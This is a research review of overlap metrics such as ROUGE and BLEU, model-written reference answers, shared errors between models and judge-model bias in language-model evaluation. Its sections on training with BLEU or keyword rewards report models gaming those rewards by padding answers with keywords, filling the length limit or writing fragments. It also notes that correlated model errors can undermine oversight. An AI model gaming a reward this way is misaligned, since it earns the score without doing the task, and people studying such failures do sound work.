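A score that is unreliable for single answers can still rank models fairly well. In *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026), ROUGE-L's correlations with ratings from a person and a judge model ranged from 0.31 to 0.52 for single answers and from 0.73 to 0.93 for model averages. BLEU-1, which counts single words, barely correlated with either rater's scores on single answers and did little better on most of the averages. ROUGE-L may have done well because radio calls use standardized wording, which leaves few ways to phrase a right answer.

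Fixed content may also explain why overlap scores can be reliable for longer legal answers. In *BenGER* (2026), people graded 45 solutions to German legal cases without knowing who had written them, and their grades had a correlation of 0.68 with ROUGE and 0.70 with BLEU. A solution has to deal with particular issues in particular legal terms, so better ones will tend to share more words with the reference. But on three collections of model-written legal solutions, ROUGE's correlation with a judge model's grades varied widely, at 0.69, 0.52 and 0.25.

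*Beyond BLEU* (Nainia, Vignes-Lebbe and colleagues, 2025) reports much weaker correlations in botany. A biodiversity expert rated 100 French answers from fine-tuned Llama models to questions such as what colour a plant's hairs are. The expert's accuracy ratings had a correlation of 0.22 with BLEU, 0.29 with ROUGE-L and 0.32 with BERTScore.

These low figures are hard to interpret because almost all the answers were good. Accuracy averaged 4.74 out of 5, so at least 74 of the 100 answers had full marks, which left little variation for a metric to track. There was also only one rater. Nainia and colleagues warn that answers with serious errors may get high metric scores, but their three printed examples all have full marks for accuracy. One of these, the answer about white hairs in the table above, got only 0.22 on ROUGE-L because it said more than the reference.

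On open-ended questions, overlap scores may do little more than separate relevant answers from irrelevant ones. *RECOM* (2026) scored five models on questions from Reddit. Their ROUGE-L averages ranged from 16.7 to 21.8 out of 100, clearly above the 11.7 to 12.8 for answers paired with random questions. But the models' ranking depended on the metric. Falcon3-10B led on BLEU-1 and ROUGE-L, while Qwen2.5-7B led on BLEU-4 and ROUGE-2.

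### When overlap is enough

The main evidence for overlap scores is ROUGE-L's 0.90 on short English answers from small, older models. *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) asks for lists of three to ten facts, such as the songs for which an artist received a particular nomination. A script splits each list into its elements and uses ROUGE-1 only to pair them with the elements of the reference. A judge model then decides whether each paired element is correct.

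A low overlap score does little harm in pairing, which only has to find the best match, but it can mislead when used to decide whether an answer agrees with the reference. For example, "NE Patriots" scores only 0.40 against "New England Patriots", although both name the same team. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran therefore use the judge for their main results and offer ROUGE as a cheaper, less discriminating alternative for early testing.

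An overlap score is probably good enough if a right answer has only one or two usual wordings, the prompt makes the expected form clear, and wrong answers share few words with right ones. Names, dates and most classification labels meet these conditions. For labels, exact matching is better still, provided the script ignores capitals and punctuation. For longer text, ROUGE-L can roughly check whether a candidate is answering the right question. It shouldn't be used to decide whether an individual answer is correct, or which of two similar models is better, unless human labels from the same task show that it can do so.

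Several recent evaluations of longer or more specialized answers favor judge models over overlap scores. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports BLEU and ROUGE as supporting figures but relies on judge models with expert-written references. *CHORD* (2026), which presents a new hallucination detector, uses a judge to label answers because ROUGE-L accepts some wrong answers and rejects some correct ones. In medicine, *MORQA* (2025) found that judge models tracked expert ratings significantly better than BLEU, ROUGE or BERTScore.

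### What carries over to proxy references

Most of these studies used references from existing datasets, so applying their findings to proxy references is an inference. The problem that a question can have many right answers should apply just as much to proxy references, since it doesn't depend on who wrote the reference.

The length problem may be milder when a stronger model writes the references. It was worst when sentences were compared with references of one or two words. If the reference model and the candidates get the same prompt, their answers will usually be closer in length, though a verbose reference model could penalize short answers. The closest case here is the Swedish half of the study by Doostmohammadi and colleagues, where a model had translated the references. ROUGE-L did worse than in English on short answers and about the same on long ones, but that could be because the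 candidates were weaker in Swedish.

Errors in the references could matter more. Santilli and colleagues told their raters to judge only whether an answer meant the same as the reference and to ignore their own knowledge. Under that rule, if the proxy reference is wrong, raters will reject a correct answer and ROUGE-L will give it a low score, so the metric will appear to agree with human judgement. Even the factual criterion used by Valjakka and colleagues counts any contradiction of the reference as an error. When human ratings are used to check a metric that relies on proxy references, raters therefore need to be allowed to mark an answer correct even if it contradicts the reference.

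## When model-written references make overlap scores more reliable

When overlap scores don't match human judgement, the cause may be poor references rather than the metric. If so, proxy references from a strong model would be better than those in some datasets, and using them should bring the scores closer to human judgement.

*BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent* (Freitag, Grangier and Caswell, 2020) argues that standard references make BLEU less reliable in machine translation. The paper ranked the 22 systems in a 2019 English-to-German news translation contest by BLEU and compared that ranking with one based on human ratings. Agreement between the two rankings (Kendall's tau) was 0.72 with the contest's own references, and rose to 0.79 when linguists reworded those references as much as possible without changing the meaning. Raters found the reworded references slightly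 less accurate (81.8 against 85.3 out of 100), so accuracy doesn't explain the gain. Freitag and colleagues think human translators tend to keep the word order and sentence structure of the source, which gives extra points to systems that do the same.

### News summaries

People wrote all the references in that study. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested model-written ones in *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization*. They wanted to compare 19 small models on 2,000 news articles but distrusted the datasets' own references, which are mostly existing text from news sites, such as an article's highlights. In an earlier study, people rated such references 3.6 out of 5 on average and summaries by language models 4.5.

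Xu and colleagues first checked whether new references would help, using three collections of summaries that people had already rated. Qwen1.5-72B and Llama 2 70B each wrote a two-sentence reference for every article. The table gives Kendall's tau between each metric's ranking of the summarization systems and the human ranking, averaged over the three collections. Relevance is how well a summary covers the important content, and coherence is how well its sentences fit together.

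| Metric | References | Relevance | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | Original | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| ROUGE-L | Qwen1.5-72B | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| ROUGE-L | Llama 2 70B | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| BERTScore | Original | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| BERTScore | Qwen1.5-72B | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| BERTScore | Llama 2 70B | 0.74 | 0.58 |

The gain on relevance is large for both metrics, but most of ROUGE-L's gain comes from XSum. Qwen's references raised ROUGE-L's tau from 0.26 to 0.71 on XSum, and from 0.67 to 0.78 and 0.37 to 0.45 on the other two collections. The printed values fit rankings of 17, 18 and 15 systems. If those system counts are right, the new references corrected the order of 30 of 136 pairs of systems on XSum, 8 of 153 on the second collection and 4 of 105 on the third. XSum's original references are the one-sentence introductions of BBC articles, which may be poor summaries to compare with. A dataset with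 better references would probably gain less.

ROUGE-L hardly improved on coherence, and it got worse with Llama 2's references. XSum is again the main cause. ROUGE-L's tau for coherence there fell from 0.68 to 0.50 with Qwen's references and to 0.37 with Llama 2's. A better reference contains more of the right content words, but ROUGE-L still can't measure whether one sentence follows from another.

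In their main comparison, Xu and colleagues used BERTScore and averaged each candidate's scores over both sets of references. They did this because either reference model might occasionally write a bad summary, and because candidates from the same series as a reference model might score higher for writing like it. The similarity in writing may explain why, on two of the four news datasets, Phi-3-Mini narrowly beat Llama 3.2 3B Instruct with Qwen's references and narrowly lost to it with Llama 2's. Averaging reduces such effects, but it can't correct a mistake that both reference models make. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a small model could earn an undeserved high score by repeating a reference model's error.

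They also had six people rate summaries that five of the small models wrote of 20 articles. BERTScore ranked the five models in the same order as the average human rating (a tau of 1). This was an easy test, because the models' BERTScores ranged from 46 to 75. The raters gave the two best models averages of 4.20 and 4.23 out of 5, and split three to three on which they preferred.

Better references may help less when the outputs being scored are strong. *References Matter* compared metrics with human ratings of summaries by four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, and found weak correlations or none. People wrote the reference summaries following detailed guidelines, so poor references are a less likely explanation for this result.

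### Preferences between chatbot answers

Chang and colleagues tested BLEU on a much wider range of tasks, using data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a request to two anonymous models and choose the better answer. They drew 900 pairs of answers, leaving out ties and very short or long texts, and kept the 889 for which every reference model gave a valid reply. In each pair, the answer with the higher BLEU score was counted as the preferred one. The table shows how often each method agreed with the user, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

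| Method | Agreement with users |
|---|---|
| BLEU, one reference by Qwen2.5-0.5B | 60.9% |
| Always choose the longer answer | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
| BLEU, one reference by Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o | over 72% |
| BLEU, five references by different models | 74.2% |
| Reward model, 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
| Reward model, 27 billion parameters | 75.6% or 77.6% |

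A *reward model* is trained on human preferences to give any answer a single score. The paper reports 75.6% for the larger reward model in its introduction and 77.6% in its results, and both figures were still there in October 2025. BLEU with five references is either 1.4 or 3.4 points behind. With 889 pairs, each percentage has a margin of error of about three points, so BLEU came close to models built for this purpose. Averaging BLEU with a reward model's score beat either alone, which suggests they measure partly different qualities.

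These figures look much better than the 0.48 that Doostmohammadi and colleagues found for ROUGE-L on long English answers, but this test was easier because it had no ties and both answers in a pair responded to the same request. ROUGE-L and BERTScore did about as well as BLEU on this test.

### Strength, number and length of references

The reference model has to be reasonably strong. When a model with 0.5 billion parameters wrote the references, BLEU did worse than always picking the longer answer.

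A stronger reference model doesn't always make overlap scores more reliable. Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of the strongest models of the time, yet its references gave lower agreement than Claude's or GPT-4o's, probably because of their length. Across the reference models, agreement tended to fall as the gap in length between references and answers grew (correlation −0.78). A team can reduce this problem by asking the reference model for answers about as long as those it expects from the candidates.

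Adding references raised agreement, though the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of their number. Chang and colleagues started with Gemini and DeepSeek-V3, then added o4-mini, Claude and Qwen-Max in that order, so some of the rise may come from adding better references, not just more of them. BLEU also sets its brevity penalty by the reference closest in length to the answer, so adding a shorter reference can remove much of the penalty caused by one that is too long. Five references raised agreement by about two points at most over a single reference from Claude or GPT-4o.

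Other evidence on whether more references help is mixed. In *References Matter*, agreement with people tended to rise with the number of human references. In the translation study, the best reworded reference alone gave a tau of 0.79, while pooling either two ordinary translations or all four versions gave 0.75. Freitag and colleagues explain that ordinary translations share the same patterns, so a second one adds little variety. Model-written references could have the same weakness, because models' texts vary less than people's.

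Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle. Chang and colleagues paid $237 for 50,000 references from Claude, and at that rate a set of 1,000 would have cost under $5.

Reliability also depends on the kind of task. On 18,219 Chatbot Arena pairs, with Claude as the reference model, BLEU did best on writing and code and poorly on mathematics and reasoning. Chang and colleagues attribute the weak results mainly to equivalent expressions that look different. If the reference ends in "x = 1/2", an answer of "x = 0.5" loses matches even though it's right.

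### BLEU as a training reward

Training a model to maximize a metric tests the metric harder than comparing finished answers does, because the model may find ways to raise the score without writing better answers. *EVA* (2026), which presents a model that answers questions about videos, still uses overlap this way, with the average of ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L as the reward for open-ended answers.

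Chang and colleagues trained models to maximize BLEU with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. For each instruction, the model writes a group of answers, eight in this case, and a reward function scores them. Each answer then gets an *advantage*:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Suppose a group of four answers has BLEU scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.30. The average is 0.20 and the standard deviation 0.07, so the advantages are −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. Scores of 0.50, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.70 would give the same advantages. BLEU scores can therefore be useful for training even though a single score means little on its own, as long as better answers to the same instruction tend to score higher.

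The researchers collected 50,000 instructions, mostly for writing tasks, and trained each model on the 5,000 where its first attempts had the lowest BLEU scores. People wrote 45% of the references in the collection, and models wrote the rest. For comparison, the researchers trained models with the smaller reward model, with random rewards, and by *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains a model directly on the reference text. The table gives average scores on four benchmarks of difficult user requests, with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge model.

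| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | not tested |
| BLEU reward | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| Fine-tuning, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Fine-tuning, same number of steps as BLEU | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |

The Llama model had already been fine-tuned once on the full collection, because the original model was too weak at following instructions to use as a starting point.

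Training with BLEU as the reward improved all three models and came close to the reward model's results on two of them. Random rewards did little for one Qwen model and harmed the other, so the gains came from information in the BLEU scores. But fine-tuning for the same number of steps did better than BLEU on both Qwen models and about equally well on Llama. No way of matching the two methods is perfectly fair, but these results give a team that already has good references little reason to prefer BLEU rewards to ordinary fine-tuning.

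The gains also depended on the choice of data. In smaller runs with Qwen2.5-7B, training on the 1,000 instructions with the lowest initial BLEU scores gave an average of 45.3, while training on the 1,000 with the highest gave 33.4, slightly worse than no training. With the same 1,000 difficult instructions and references from a single model, the results were:

| Reference model | Average score after training |
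|---|---|
| o4-mini | 42.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 42.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 41.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.6 |

References from a model with 8 billion parameters worked about as well as those from far stronger models, but training on Gemini's references produced almost no gain. Gemini's references averaged 670 tokens, while the training runs cut answers off at 512, so the brevity penalty would have pushed the model to fill the available space regardless of content. Chang and colleagues describe a "moderately strong" correlation of 0.34 between a reference model's agreement with users and the result of training on its references. With only five reference models, that could easily be chance.

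In the human evaluation, two people compared 120 pairs of answers from the BLEU-trained and reward-model-trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B, without knowing which was which. One judged the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good in 67.5% of cases and the other in 52.5%. These figures count ties in BLEU's favour, so the second person preferred the reward-model-trained model's answer 47.5% of the time. Both were co-authors of the paper, though they hadn't helped set up the task, and they agreed with each other only modestly (a Cohen's kappa of 0.34, excluding ties). The results support the claim that the two models were roughly comparable, but the evaluation could have missed a moderate difference.

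In *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) separately tested BLEU rewards with 10,000 references written by GPT-4o mini, using randomly selected instructions instead of the hardest ones. Training with BLEU raised Qwen2.5-7B's score across five benchmarks from 11.6 to 31.6, compared with 36.3 for fine-tuning on the same instructions and 37.3 for training with a reward model. BLEU also came third with the 3-billion-parameter version. BLEU achieved over 70% of the reward model's gain, but the near tie that Chang and colleagues reported may depend on how they chose their data.

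### When optimizing overlap makes text worse

Earlier attempts went much worse. In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) trained a news summarizer in three ways: to predict the next word of the reference, to maximize ROUGE-L, and to do both at once. Five raters then scored summaries of 100 articles on a scale of 1 to 10.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
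|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next word | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model with the highest ROUGE scores wrote the least readable summaries. Its summary of a motor-racing story began well, then broke down into fragments such as "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races." It scored 50.0 on ROUGE-1, while the next-word model's summary of the same story scored 41.6. When ROUGE-2 was the reward, summaries nearly always ran to the maximum length and often stopped mid-sentence. Adding next-word prediction fixed these problems, probably because it penalizes word sequences that no writer would produce.

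An evaluator who looked only at ROUGE would have picked the worst of the three models. *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (2019) argues that using ROUGE as both the reward and the measure of success likely amplifies its faults. *Advancing Speech Understanding in Speech-Aware Language Models with GRPO* (2025) found a milder version of this with spoken questions, where training on one overlap metric gave the best score on that metric but usually worse scores on the others. Chang and colleagues avoided the problem by judging their models with other measures.

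They credit their better result to stronger starting models, better references and better training algorithms, but they didn't test these causes separately. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025) also used modern models and GRPO, but had poor results. Its references were Reddit answers, web text and answers by text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022. On GPT-4's ratings from 1 to 5, training on ROUGE-L lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's score from 3.21 to 2.62 and the 3-billion-parameter version's from 3.59 to 3.37. Training on BERTScore also lowered both models' scores. Human raters, however, scored the larger model about the same before and after ROUGE-L training (3.21 and 3.31).

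Weak references are a plausible cause. The starting models were already instruction-tuned and may have written better answers than many of the references, so moving closer to the references could make their answers worse. Chang and colleagues mostly started from models without that tuning, which could improve more from any decent example. However, the two studies also used different metrics, which may explain part of the difference.

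Small changes to a reward can also matter a great deal. Jiang and colleagues designed a reward that checks an answer's length and format and compares the order and frequency of keywords in the answer with those in the reference. The keywords come from the reference and make up about 15% of its text. The 3-billion-parameter model trained on this reward averaged 31.1. When they instead counted only the share of keywords present, the average fell to 17.8, because the model learned to write very long answers containing as many keywords as possible.

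### Preferred answers and correct answers

Agreement with people's preferences is weaker evidence of correctness than it may seem. A Chatbot Arena user chooses between two answers even if both are wrong. The user may not know the right answer and may choose partly on length or layout. The 74.2% figure therefore measures how well BLEU predicts these choices. BLEU did poorly on mathematics, where correctness matters most.

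Chang and colleagues also measured factual accuracy with VeriScore, which splits an answer into claims and checks each against web search results. The score depends on the share of claims that the results support and on whether the answer has enough supported claims. The BLEU-trained Qwen2.5-7B scored highest on two of three question sets, with 89.0 against 87.0 for the version trained with a reward model on one and 54.2 against 50.5 on the other. The two versions tied on the third. This is evidence that BLEU training didn't reduce factual accuracy to match more phrases, but an answer can be wrong even when most of its claims are supported. When asked the age of the world's oldest living person, the BLEU-trained model gave the name Kane Tanaka, who had died in 2022, and described her as still alive in October 2023. VeriScore marked most of the answer's 19 claims as supported, including the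 claim that she was the oldest living person. The models trained by the other methods gave the same wrong name.

Summaries can also be equally similar to a good reference but differ in accuracy. In the comparison by Xu and colleagues, Qwen2-1.5B and its instruction-tuned version had almost identical average BERTScores, 71.38 and 71.40. A separate model that checks summaries against their articles classified 96.5% of the base model's summaries as consistent with the source, compared with 92.5% of the instruction-tuned version's.

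None of these studies tested task understanding by changing the instructions, but Li and colleagues describe a failure that an overlap score could easily miss. When asked to categorize machine learning, natural language processing and robotics, the models trained on ROUGE-L and BERTScore tended to define each term instead. Such an answer names all three technologies and uses much of the vocabulary of a good reference, but it doesn't categorize them.

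## How the choice of reference model changes the ranking

Two of the small news summarizers described earlier swapped ranks on some datasets when a different model wrote the references. A reference model's errors can affect the ranking because a candidate gains points for repeating them and loses points for giving the right answer. The model's style also affects the ranking by favouring candidates that were trained on its outputs.

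### Matching a reference that is sometimes wrong

The effect of errors is easiest to calculate when every item has one right answer and the score is the share of items on which candidate and reference agree. Suppose the reference is right on 80 of every 100 items. Candidate A is right on 90, and its errors are independent of the reference's. When both are wrong, they give the same wrong answer a quarter of the time. Candidate B is right on only 75, but it shares 73 of the reference's 80 right answers and repeats 16 of its 20 errors.

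| Items out of 100 | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 72 | 73 |
| Only the reference right | 8 | 7 |
| Only the candidate right | 18 | 2 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 0.5 | 16 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 1.5 | 2 |
| **Candidate right** | **90** | **75** |
| **Candidate matches the reference** | **72.5** | **89** |

B answers 15 fewer items correctly than A but matches the reference on 16.5 more. Most of the points A loses are on the 18 items where it is right and the reference is wrong.

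A candidate that answered everything correctly would match this reference on 80 items, so correct answers alone can't earn a score higher than the reference's accuracy. Any higher score must include some of the reference's errors. B scored 89%, so an evaluator who knew only that the reference was right on 80% of items could tell that B repeats the reference's errors on at least 9% of items.

Wrong references don't always change the order of the candidates. If the reference is right on a share *r* of items and a candidate on a share *a*, with independent errors, they match on

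*ra* + *c*(1 − *r*)(1 − *a*)

where *c* is how often two wrong answers coincide. With *r* = 0.8 and *c* = 0.25, this equals 0.05 + 0.75*a*. Each extra point of accuracy adds three-quarters of a point to the score, so candidates with independent errors stay in the right order but move closer together. By this formula B would score 61%.

A sufficiently accurate reference ranks two candidates correctly even when one is closely related to it. Let *e* be the share of items the reference gets wrong, and let *a* and *b* be the accuracies of A and B, where A is the more accurate. At worst, A loses a point and B gains one on every item the reference gets wrong, so A scores at least *a* − *e* and B at most *b* + *e*. A is therefore certain to rank first if *e* is less than half the gap in accuracy. For a gap of 15 points, the reference has to be wrong on fewer than 7.5% of items, and for a gap of 2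 points, on fewer than 1%. Few proxy references are likely to be accurate enough to guarantee the order of such closely matched candidates.

Free-text scores have no clear ceiling, because overlap metrics give wrong answers partial credit, but errors in the reference shift scores in the same direction. Suppose the reference model had written the dangerous answer from the earlier example, "Yes, taking ibuprofen with warfarin lowers the risk of bleeding." A candidate that repeated it would score 1.00 on ROUGE-L, while the correct "No, taking ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of bleeding" would score 0.80.

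### How often models share errors

Candidate B is an extreme case because it gives the same wrong answer as the reference on 16 of the 18 items (89%) that both get wrong. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this rate for real models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On the Helm leaderboard, where 71 models answered 14,042 four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same option 60% of the time on average. Random choices among the wrong options would match 33% of the time. Two closely related Llama models reached 97%. On a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the average over 349 models was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

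Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did accurate models from different companies. On Helm, having the same developer was associated with about 2 more points of agreement on wrong answers, while a one-standard-deviation increase in either model's accuracy was associated with more than 5 additional points. On the Hugging Face data, the same-company association was larger, at about 7 points, and having the same architecture was associated with about 8. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also finds that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable, and that instruction tuning strengthens the trend.

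Kim and colleagues then used individual models as answer keys, which tests the arithmetic above on real data. They took the most accurate model from each company on Helm and graded the other models against its answers. Each key overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the reference model, especially those from the same company, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. A reference model that is clearly better than every candidate avoids the understatement but still overstates the candidates' accuracy.

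The size of these effects depends on how often two models go wrong on the same items. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, split this into two parts. If two models have error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have a correlation of *ρ*, both are wrong on a share

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The first term is the overlap that chance alone would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated errors. Among 15 open-weight models that judged whether claims were true, this correlation averaged 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. These averages come from reading the models' verdicts from their internal activations with one simple method.

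In a more typical version of the example based on these figures, A comes from a different family from the reference (*ρ* = 0.26) and B from the same family (*ρ* = 0.36). When either model and the reference are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time, as on Helm. With the same accuracies as before, A matches the reference on 78% of items and B on 73%, so the order is right, although the gap has shrunk from 15 points to 5. If B and the reference gave the same wrong answer on 90% of the items they both missed, B would overtake A at a correlation of about 0.42, compared with 0.75 in the original example. A correlation of 0.42 isn't far above the same-family average, but correlations measured on true-or-false claims may not carry over exactly to other tasks.

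Choosing a reference model from another family helps less than the lower correlation suggests. Gorbett and colleagues found that pairs of models from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims, compared with 8.9% for pairs from different families. With a second way of reading the activations, the figures were 8.4% and 8.9%, so the small advantage disappeared. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of pair matters far more than whether the two models share a family.

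Evaluators may not know which models are related. On Helm, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. Scoring against several reference models helps only with errors they don't share, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) warns that shared errors can make a consensus look stronger than it is.

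### Models graded on their own material

A reference model can itself be one of the models being ranked. In *Silencer*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven models generate benchmarks in mathematics and language understanding, then tested all seven on each one. To compare benchmarks of different difficulty, they divided each model's accuracy by the group's average. A model's relative score was higher on its own benchmark than on a human-made one, by an average of 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. A model at the group average would therefore rise from 1.00 to about 1.10 in mathematics.

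They also changed one part of the benchmark at a time to find out where this advantage came from.

| What the tested model supplied | Gain, mathematics | Gain, language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| The answers, for human-written questions | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| The choice of questions | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| The wording of human-written questions | 0.021 | 0.006 |

In the first row, people write the questions and a model writes the answers, as with proxy references. This arrangement accounts for most of the bias. Yuan and colleagues explain that a model tends to make the same mistakes when it writes the answer key as when it takes the test. The result in the second row is less certain because another model, o3-mini, replaced the human annotators.

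Wording had little effect here because the tests scored final answers, so a model gained nothing by phrasing its explanation like the reference. ROUGE-L scores free text by the wording it shares with the reference, so wording could have a much larger effect there. Yuan and colleagues reduced the bias by letting each model revise its answers after seeing the other models' answers, varying the questions' topics and wording, and combining the resulting benchmarks. The average correlation with results on human-made benchmarks rose from 0.655 to 0.833.

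Some teams also ask the reference model to write the instructions. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) studied this in translation, mainly from languages with little training data, such as Bemba and Aymara. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 wrote source texts, translated them into English and graded the translations without references. Each model ranked itself first. Claude's average rank over four languages (1 is best) was 1.12 by its own grading, 1.56 by Gemini's and 1.78 by GPT-4.1's. Claude came last in both of the other models' rankings.

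Asking a model for a reference can also change which questions it writes. When the models had to supply a reference translation with each source text, they wrote texts that were easier for them to translate. Gemini's average error score on Bemba fell from 8.49 to 2.73, though the other two models' scores fell by less than 0.6. A reference model that writes both the questions and the answers may therefore avoid topics it would answer poorly, and the ranking would then not reflect a candidate's advantage on those topics.

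These results probably overstate the problem for English instructions. Xu and colleagues chose languages in which the models differ in quality, and found that a model's texts are most distinctive in the languages for which it has the least training data. However, they also found self-bias on open-ended Chatbot Arena tasks. They still consider a frontier model a reliable source of benchmarks for open-source models when the gap in quality is large, which fits the arithmetic above.

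### Candidates trained on the reference model's outputs

A candidate model from a different company can still write like the reference model if it was trained on that model's outputs. *On Learning to Summarize with Large Language Models as References* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2023) provides the most direct evidence of how this affects a ranking by ROUGE.

BART, a model of about 350 million parameters, was first trained on about 10,000 summaries of news articles by GPT-3.5. Two versions were then trained further. BART.GPT-4 learned to reproduce GPT-4's summaries. For BRIO.GPT-4, GPT-4 ranked eight candidate summaries of each article, and the model learned to assign more probability to the higher-ranked ones. BRIO.GPT-4 therefore learned more about which summaries GPT-4 rated highly and less about GPT-4's exact wording.

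The table below gives ROUGE-1 scores on 100 test articles, with each of two models as the reference. The two column headings appear to be swapped in the paper. A summary scores 100 when compared with itself, but the paper lists GPT-4's score of 100 under "GPT-3.5" and GPT-3.5's under "GPT-4". The table here switches the headings so that each model scores 100 against itself.

| Model | GPT-4 references | GPT-3.5 references |
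|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100 | 63.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 63.4 | 100 |
| BART.GPT-4 | 63.2 | 62.1 |
| BRIO.GPT-4 | 58.7 | 62.8 |
| text-davinci-003 | 56.1 | 58.1 |
| text-davinci-002 | 55.2 | 55.3 |
| Alpaca | 54.8 | 53.4 |
| BART trained on the dataset's own references | 50.8 | 50.5 |

With GPT-4 references, BART.GPT-4 scored level with GPT-3.5, but experts who compared summaries of 50 articles, counting a tie as a win for both sides, favoured GPT-3.5 by 35 wins to 18. BRIO.GPT-4 scored 4.6 points lower than BART.GPT-4 on ROUGE-1 but won their direct comparison by 39 to 17.

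Changing the reference model reverses the order of the two small models. BART.GPT-4 leads BRIO.GPT-4 by 4.6 points with GPT-4 references but trails it by 0.7 points with GPT-3.5 references. The 0.7-point gap is small enough to be chance with 100 articles. The loss of BART.GPT-4's lead is clearer, so a large part of that lead seems to come from resembling GPT-4 in particular. Both small models score close to 62 against GPT-3.5, perhaps because both had first trained on its summaries.

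The expert results are not very reliable. The experts were the paper's co-authors, and they made the same choice only 55% of the time, with an agreement score of 0.044 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Still, leaving out ties, the results were 32 to 15 for GPT-3.5 and 33 to 11 for BRIO.GPT-4, margins that would be unlikely if raters had no preference. Crowd workers, who compared 100 articles, also preferred GPT-3.5 to BART.GPT-4, by 62 to 41. But they preferred it to BRIO.GPT-4 by nearly the same margin, 61 to 39, so their ratings are no evidence that BRIO.GPT-4 was the better small model.

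ROUGE matched the experts' judgment on one large difference. The version of BART trained on the dataset's own references had the lowest score in the table, and the experts preferred GPT-3.5 to it by 49 to 2. Training on better summaries clearly improved the model and raised its ROUGE-1 from 50.8 to 63.2. But the new score overstated the improvement, because it put the small model level with GPT-3.5.

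In a separate test with text-davinci-003 as the reference model, a BART trained on that model's summaries scored 59.5 and GPT-3.5 scored 58.1. Liu and colleagues didn't report a human comparison of the two, but given the other results, BART was probably not better.

A student model can inherit habits from its teacher that lower its score when an unrelated model writes the references. Alpaca beat both GPT-4 and a small LLaMA model trained on GPT-4's answers on ROUGE-L against the text-davinci-002 answers that Honovich and colleagues had collected. GPT-4 and the model trained on its answers both added chatty extra words to short answers. Yet Peng and colleagues report that people who compared the two small models on 252 other instructions found the GPT-4-trained one more helpful 54% of the time and Alpaca more helpful 20% of the time. Most comparisons of honesty and harmlessness were ties,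 with Alpaca slightly ahead.

Alpaca was trained on outputs from text-davinci-003, the successor to the model that wrote the references. Some of its lead may therefore come from having learned to answer like a related model. But Alpaca's answers were also shorter, which could have helped them match short references from any model, and the test can't separate the two effects.

### Preference leakage

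Judge models can also favour models trained on their own answers. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts. They trained separate copies of Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-14B on each set of answers, then had the three large models compare the trained copies' answers to other questions.

Their measure is how much a student's win rate exceeds its two-judge average when its own teacher is the judge. If a student wins 60% of comparisons when its teacher judges and 40% when the other judge does, its average is 50% and the excess is 10 points, or 20% of that average. The table gives the mean excess for the two students in each pair, averaged over two benchmarks.

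| Teachers and judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The bias was large in both pairings that included Gemini and almost absent between GPT-4o and Llama. One possible reason is that GPT-4o and Llama have similar preferences, so each rates the other's students about as highly as its own. In that case, the near-zero result would hide a bias that the two judges share.

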